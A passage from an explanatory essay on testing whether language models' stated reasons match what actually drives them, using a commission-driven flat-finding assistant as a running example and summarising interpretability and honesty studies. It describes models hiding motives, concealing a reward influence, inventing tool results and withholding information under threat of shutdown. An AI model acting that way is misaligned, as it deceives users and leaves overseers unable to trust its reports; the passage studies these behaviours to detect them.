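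In three cases the model walked into a wall, although it correctly identified the way as blocked when asked separately. It may not have used that information when it moved.

### Advice that departs from stated values

The same doubt arises about values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared models' stated values with the advice they give. They wrote 4,941 requests for advice and used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement and tradition. For each request, the model first stated whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or be neutral about each value. It then gave its advice twice, once immediately and once after writing four steps of reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice supported.

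The comparison covered all four models on 500 of the requests. A score of 1 would mean the advice matched the stated values perfectly, and random labels scored about 0.3.

| Model | Advice given immediately | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

Reasoning made the match between principles and behaviour slightly worse for three models and slightly better for Gemini. Rakshit and colleagues use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make behaviour follow the principles.

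The change was small on their second measure, which scores each value as +1, 0 or −1, adds up the differences between what the model said and what it advised, and divides the total by 20. If a model said it would encourage three values and its advice was neutral about them, the distance would be 3/20 = 0.15. Over the full set of requests, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685 without reasoning and 0.1785 with it, which is a total difference of about 3.4 and 3.6 points, respectively, across the ten values before dividing by 20.

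The gap between stated values and advice is much larger than the effect of reasoning, but not all of it is contradiction. Both measures score silence about a value as neutral. If a model's stated values favour encouraging security but its advice doesn't touch on it, this counts as a departure from those values. The scores therefore don't distinguish leaving a value out from acting against it, much as hint tests can confuse an incomplete trace with a false one. GPT-4o's traces often raised power, achievement or stimulation when its final advice didn't. This could be suppression, but a sensible adviser also considers things and decides not to mention them.

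Rakshit and colleagues also tried to repair the mismatch. When they corrected GPT-4o's trace to fit its stated values and had it write new advice from that trace, the match improved only from 0.432 to 0.444. Rewriting the advice directly raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577. The trace seems to have affected the advice much less than the borrowed traces affected moves in the grid. But the same automatic judge guided the corrections and scored the results, which favours direct rewriting because it changes the text being scored. Human raters, who didn't know which version was which, thought the advice from corrected traces fitted the stated values better in 57 to 60% of comparisons, excluding ties. Correcting the trace may therefore have had more effect than the automatic scores suggest.

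## How to detect a gap between stated and actual motives

Ruth has given up on her neighbour and asked an AI assistant to find her a new flat. It keeps recommending expensive ones. The letting company that runs the assistant earns a commission that varies by flat, and each listing includes the amount. Ruth's friend, who tests AI systems for a living, offers to find out why the assistant recommends these flats. None of the methods in the previous sections would settle this alone, but he can learn more by combining them in a sensible order.

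### Work out the motive before asking about it

The friend has the assistant choose between many pairs of flats and estimates how heavily it weighs five attributes. If the assistant is a language model, he can also use the probability it gives each option. Atkinson and colleagues did this because a choice made with 98% probability reveals more about how a model weighs the attributes than one made with 52%.

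Suppose he gets the weights below. Reports A and B are two answers the assistant might give when he asks how much each attribute mattered.

| Attribute | Weight inferred from choices | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Kitchen quality | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rent | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Distance from Ruth's work | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
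| Correlation with the weights | | 0.99 | 0.08 |

To calculate the correlations, he subtracts 0.1, the average of each column, from every number. He then multiplies each weight by the matching number in the report and adds up the products. For Report A the sum is 1.05. He divides it by √(1.30 × 0.86) to correct for how spread out the two columns are, which gives a correlation of 0.99. For Report B the sum is 0.07, and the correlation is 0.07 / √(1.30 × 0.66), or 0.08.

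Most behaviour doesn't come with a list of attributes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator to look for causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on what happened when the prompt changed. They don't treat the investigator's explanations as the truth, because many probably miss other causes.

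Starting this way keeps the friend from mistaking a good justification for a motive, since he hasn't heard any justification yet. He could still identify the wrong attribute as the cause. If the flats with high commissions also have the best photographs, the assistant may be responding to the photographs. A cause also need not be a reason. The names "max" and "min" misled Gemma, but it probably didn't treat them as a reason for its answer, just as Roberto didn't choose his stockings for their position.

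### Ask in a separate conversation

The friend then asks the assistant about its weights in a new conversation that contains none of its recommendations, so that it can't work out the weights from its choices the way he did.

Even a new conversation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the assistant keeps a log of its past recommendations, opens it and produces Report A. The report is accurate, and probably not by luck, because fewer than one in a thousand lists of random weights would match so closely. But the friend has no evidence yet that the report is grounded. The assistant may have learned about its preference for commission from the log, as anyone else could, without drawing on whatever makes it prefer those flats.

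He can rule this out by blocking access to the log. However, the assistant might still have memorised a fact about itself during training.

### Compare the report with an outsider's guess

The friend now asks someone who knows about renting but hasn't seen the assistant's choices to guess the weights. The outsider's guess is very close to Report B, because most people want a big flat with a good kitchen, a low rent and a short journey to work. Report B would therefore not have shown self-knowledge even if it had been right.

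Report A does much better than this outsider, so common sense can't explain its success. But if the assistant could read its log, the outsider should be able to read it too, and would then probably do just as well.

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict whether a change to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. The outsider did as well as the model predicting itself. In the main experiments, training greatly improved the models' predictions, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. So the models had learned something about how they behave, but apparently nothing that an outsider couldn't learn. Singh and colleagues used the same logic in their input-matched controls, with a much simpler outsider, a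 classifier that sees only part of the prompt.

As in the job application study, a tie with the outsider wouldn't prove that the report is ungrounded. A win wouldn't prove that it is grounded either, because the assistant could have memorised the answer.

### Change the cause and ask again

The friend has to change the preference to find out whether the report depends on it. Suppose he retrains the assistant until its weight on commission is 0 and its other weights are unchanged. A grounded report should now put commission at about 0 instead of 0.6. If the assistant is repeating a stored fact or reading an old log, it will probably still report 0.6.

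He should look at that one number rather than the overall correlation, because an unchanged Report A would still correlate at 0.84 with the new weights, even though it would now be wrong about the one motive he is investigating.

If behaviour and report change together, that is good evidence but not proof. If he had simply told the assistant to ignore commission, it could have repeated the instruction when he asked about its weights. Retraining risks causal bypassing, since it could teach the assistant a new fact about itself along with the new preference. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett recommend changing the state in a way that could plausibly produce the right report only through the state itself.

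This is hard to do, and a commenter on their post doubted that even Lindsey's concept injection manages it. A playwright offered $1,000 to work the word "aardvark" into a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain might have the patient say "yes, I feel something" just to set up the word. Similarly, a model inclined by an injection to talk about aardvarks might say that it detects a thought because this lets it mention aardvarks next. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could still name any concept, which removed the advantage of saying yes, and the results were similar. The commenter thought this was decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, though not conclusive.

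The friend could reduce the risk by changing the preference in several unrelated ways, since it is unlikely that they would all bypass the preference and still produce the right report.

He can also change the circumstances to find out what the assistant is trying to achieve. Suppose the letting company tells the assistant that the company will now earn a fixed fee whichever flat Ruth takes, but leaves the old commission figures in the listings. By Ward and colleagues' test, an assistant that intended to earn commission should stop favouring flats with high figures. If it still favours them, the figures themselves may be triggering the choice. Report A would still give the correct weight, but "I was trying to earn the company more money" would be false.

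### Turn the model's activations into text

If the friend has access to the model's internal workings, he can look for the cause there. He could use attribution similarity, Atkinson and colleagues' measure of how far choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of a model. A newer tool gives him something easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. To make one, a researcher would:

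1. Record the model's activations at one layer and one point in a text.
2. Give them to one copy, the "verbaliser", which writes a short description of what they represent.
3. Give only this description to the other copy, the "reconstructor", which tries to recreate the original activations from it.
4. Train both copies to make the recreated activations as close as possible to the originals.

The score is the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip:

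score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activations)

If the reconstructor's squared error is 3 and always guessing the average would give 10, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

This training does not require a description to be true, or even readable. To make the descriptions readable, the team first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, so some of the verbaliser's talk about thoughts may come from Claude's guesses.

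The descriptions often contain invented details, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later reduced confabulation with a training signal that accounts for all the activations a description could fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for recurring themes and then checking them with another method.

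One of the team's checks comes close to the test the friend wants. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random pattern did. So the tool found an unstated influence, and changing it changed the behaviour. However, small changes to the prompt could alter the model's original behaviour, and the team couldn't reproduce that behaviour through the public version of the model.

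### Why naming a state doesn't explain the action

Anthropic presented the method in its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, as one that "does speak for itself—literally". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this promises too much, because a description can be good enough to recreate a state while being wrong about what the state does.

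A description of a model's internal state might have two parts, one linking the state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and one saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to rebuild the state. Someone could then replace the other part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true. To find out which claim is right, a researcher would have to alter the state and see what the model does.

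Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support this. They deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim hurt it more if the claim was related to the text. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right subject rather than accuracy. All of these claims were about the text the model was reading, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing.

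*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that closely matching a model's activations may not be enough to reproduce the corresponding behaviour.

Ruth's assistant, for example, reads a commission figure in every listing, so a description of its activations would probably mention commission whether or not commission affected its choice. If the description added that the assistant was picking the most profitable flat, the friend couldn't tell from the score whether the verbaliser had detected this or made a plausible guess.

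Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help an AI model predict behaviour. They gave the model a conversation and asked it whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The descriptions didn't improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that read activations. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

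In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found a similar limit in a variation on the hint experiments. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. Another model tried to determine this from the verbaliser's description. Its accuracy rose early in the verbaliser's training and then stopped improving, and better versions of the tool didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

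The tool has done better at finding hidden aims that researchers implanted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Shenoy and colleagues never got a model to report this kind of aim with their adapter, but AI auditors with the tool could identify it without seeing the training data. Karvonen and colleagues think implanted aims are easier to find because they show up as ideas unrelated to the conversation, whereas ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt. Ruth's friend has the harder kind of case, because commission is in the prompt.

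Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't treat the score as proof and checked their main findings in other ways. Their more worrying point is that these checks are hardest where people most want the tool, such as with a model that hides its aims, because nobody knows the right answer. A researcher can still edit a description there and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as with the odd and even numbers. Šekrst and Geld object that this wouldn't show whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. That is true, but the friend mainly needs to know whether commission is driving the recommendations, which he can find out without deciding what to call the state.

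### Tell a lie from a confabulation

If the earlier steps show that the assistant's Report B is wrong, the friend still doesn't know whether the assistant is lying about the effect of commission or has no access to it.

The way an agent explains its behaviour doesn't help much in judging whether the explanation is true. It could give a false explanation in the same words every time, because a conventional story is easy to repeat. Contradictions are more informative, since they show that at least one answer is wrong. Confidence is also a poor guide. In a choice-blindness experiment described by Šekrst and Geld, Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface and found that people could be highly confident in incorrect reports. Detail doesn't make an explanation more likely to be true either. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour, the explanations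 misled capable readers with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

Signs that the assistant registered the real cause are more useful. In people, one such sign is that their pupils widen after a photograph is swapped. If the assistant left the commission out of its messages to Ruth but ranked the flats by commission in its reports to the letting company, this would suggest that it can use the information and is choosing whom to tell.

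A model's activations can also help reveal a gap. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", which may mean that the activations represented the result as fake. But this measure varied so much between training runs that they didn't use it to compare versions of their own tool.

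The timing of any sign of deception also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to deception only when the model wrote its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

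A model can also hold information that it can't put into words. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer details such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. It usually did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself, though it had no obvious reason to hide these facts. So even if the assistant shows signs of having registered the commission, it may not be lying, just as P.S. wasn't lying about the snow scene.

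The friend can make more progress by changing what the assistant stands to gain from being candid. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this for factual statements. It pressures a model to say something false, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. If the answers without pressure agree but contradict what the model said under pressure, the benchmark counts the statement as a lie. If those answers are inconsistent, it classes the model as having no belief on the matter. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has over 1,500 examples and six kinds of pressure, such as asking a model to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

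The same approach could work for motives. The friend would keep the recommendations fixed and change only the conditions in which he asks about them. In some conversations, he would write in the assistant's instructions that the company shuts down assistants that discuss commission. In others, he would write that the company wants a full account and that nothing bad will follow from it. He would also need a copy of the assistant that gives no weight to commission for comparison, because an invitation to confess can produce false confessions.

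Suppose the assistant never mentions commission in 20 conversations under threat but mentions it in 15 of 20 when candour is safe, while the copy mentions it in only 1 of 20 safe conversations. The assistant probably had the information and withheld it under threat. If the copy also confessed 15 times, the invitation would explain the confessions. If the assistant never mentioned commission under any conditions, it would probably be confabulating. But a model that had learned to deny the motive whatever the incentives would give the same answers, so the friend would have to look again for signs that it uses the information elsewhere.
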